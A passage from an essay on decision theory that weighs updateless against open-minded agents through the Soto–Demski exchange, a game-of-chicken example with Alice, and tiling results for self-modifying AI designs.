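But an agent can have a general reason for distrust without a specific one. Suppose Alice has played many games and has always given way when an opponent's dare gave her a new idea. Looking back, she finds that nineteen in twenty of those opponents were normal and would have backed down if she had been the sort of driver who always dares. She can't say what the next such idea will be, but she has good reason to plan to ignore it. Schipper cites an argument by Grant and Quiggin that people should infer from their past discoveries that there is more they haven't thought of. People can also learn from those discoveries how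 much changing their plans helped. Clifton's reply makes open-mindedness a reasonable default for an agent with no such experience, but a poor one for an agent whose past changes of plan turned out badly.

Soto put his argument to Demski in the comments on Demski's essay. Demski had suggested that an agent should update on which prior it endorses. Soto asked why anyone should expect this to be safe, since the prior an agent endorses is one more fact about the world, and another agent might punish it for updating on it. Demski was willing to assume that this wouldn't happen, as long as the resulting theory behaved fairly sensibly when the assumption failed.

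Demski also thought that when Omega keeps coming back, an agent could gain some of both benefits by accepting only some of the offers. Eventual Learning has this effect. Soto answered that the agent still has to choose between the benefits each time. Demski rightly saw no conflict between the two views. Mixing spreads the loss over many offers, but it doesn't help Alice, who has only one chance to swerve.

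They also disagreed about what to work on next. Soto wanted researchers to study the particular priors and environments that humans have, because he expected no general solution. Demski replied that theories usually start from simplifying assumptions and often still hold under more realistic ones. He was mainly interested in which AI designs would keep their own way of making decisions if they could rewrite it, a property called tiling. In 2024 he knew of no theorem showing that updateless agents have this property. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches basic tiling results for several versions of updateless decision theory.

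A result of this kind for open-minded agents would help answer the charge that the distinction is ad hoc, because it would show when an agent free to redraw the line would leave it where it was. Demski says that such results always depend on assumptions, so they wouldn't supply the general test that Soto thinks is impossible. But the distinction doesn't need to pass that test to escape the charge. Soto's argument shows that any line will sometimes leave an agent worse off. An agent can still have a good reason to draw one, just as it has a good reason to adopt a policy that loses $100 on tails.

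### If the line is a matter of degree

A distinction can have unclear cases without being ad hoc. The agent could have planned for tails, and the agent with the box couldn't have planned for No-mega in particular. Neither judgement depends on how we classify mathematical proofs.

In many of the unclear cases, the classification also makes no difference to what the agent does. Suppose Alice mistakenly puts the reliable traffic survey into her prior instead of planning for it. If the survey result is "wild", her prior for crazy opponents is 0.12 and she swerves. If it is "calm", her prior is 0.02 and she dares. She would do the same under the best plan. The classification matters when what happens in one branch depends on what she would do in another, as it does if opponents can forge the survey.

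Where it does matter, Alice does better to treat a doubtful case like the dare wholly as discovery or wholly as observation than to partly update on it. If she treated it as nine parts discovery and one part observation, even that small weight on the observation would make her swerve, however rare crazy opponents are.

She also does better if she decides this before the game. An opponent who knows that she is unsure can present evidence as an idea. He might call across the road, "Have you considered that one driver in five never swerves?" The possibility that some drivers never swerve is new to her, so she should add it to her prior, but the figure of one in five is a claim from someone who gains if she believes it. If she has already decided to treat any such figure as an observation, she can consider the possibility without letting him choose its probability.

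There is no such rule for the mathematical statement that the agent learns together with its proof. Until someone explains what a reasoner with limited time should have believed about P, the charge of ad hocness is fair in this case, because a defender can set r at one half to make the agent pay or at 1 to make it refuse.
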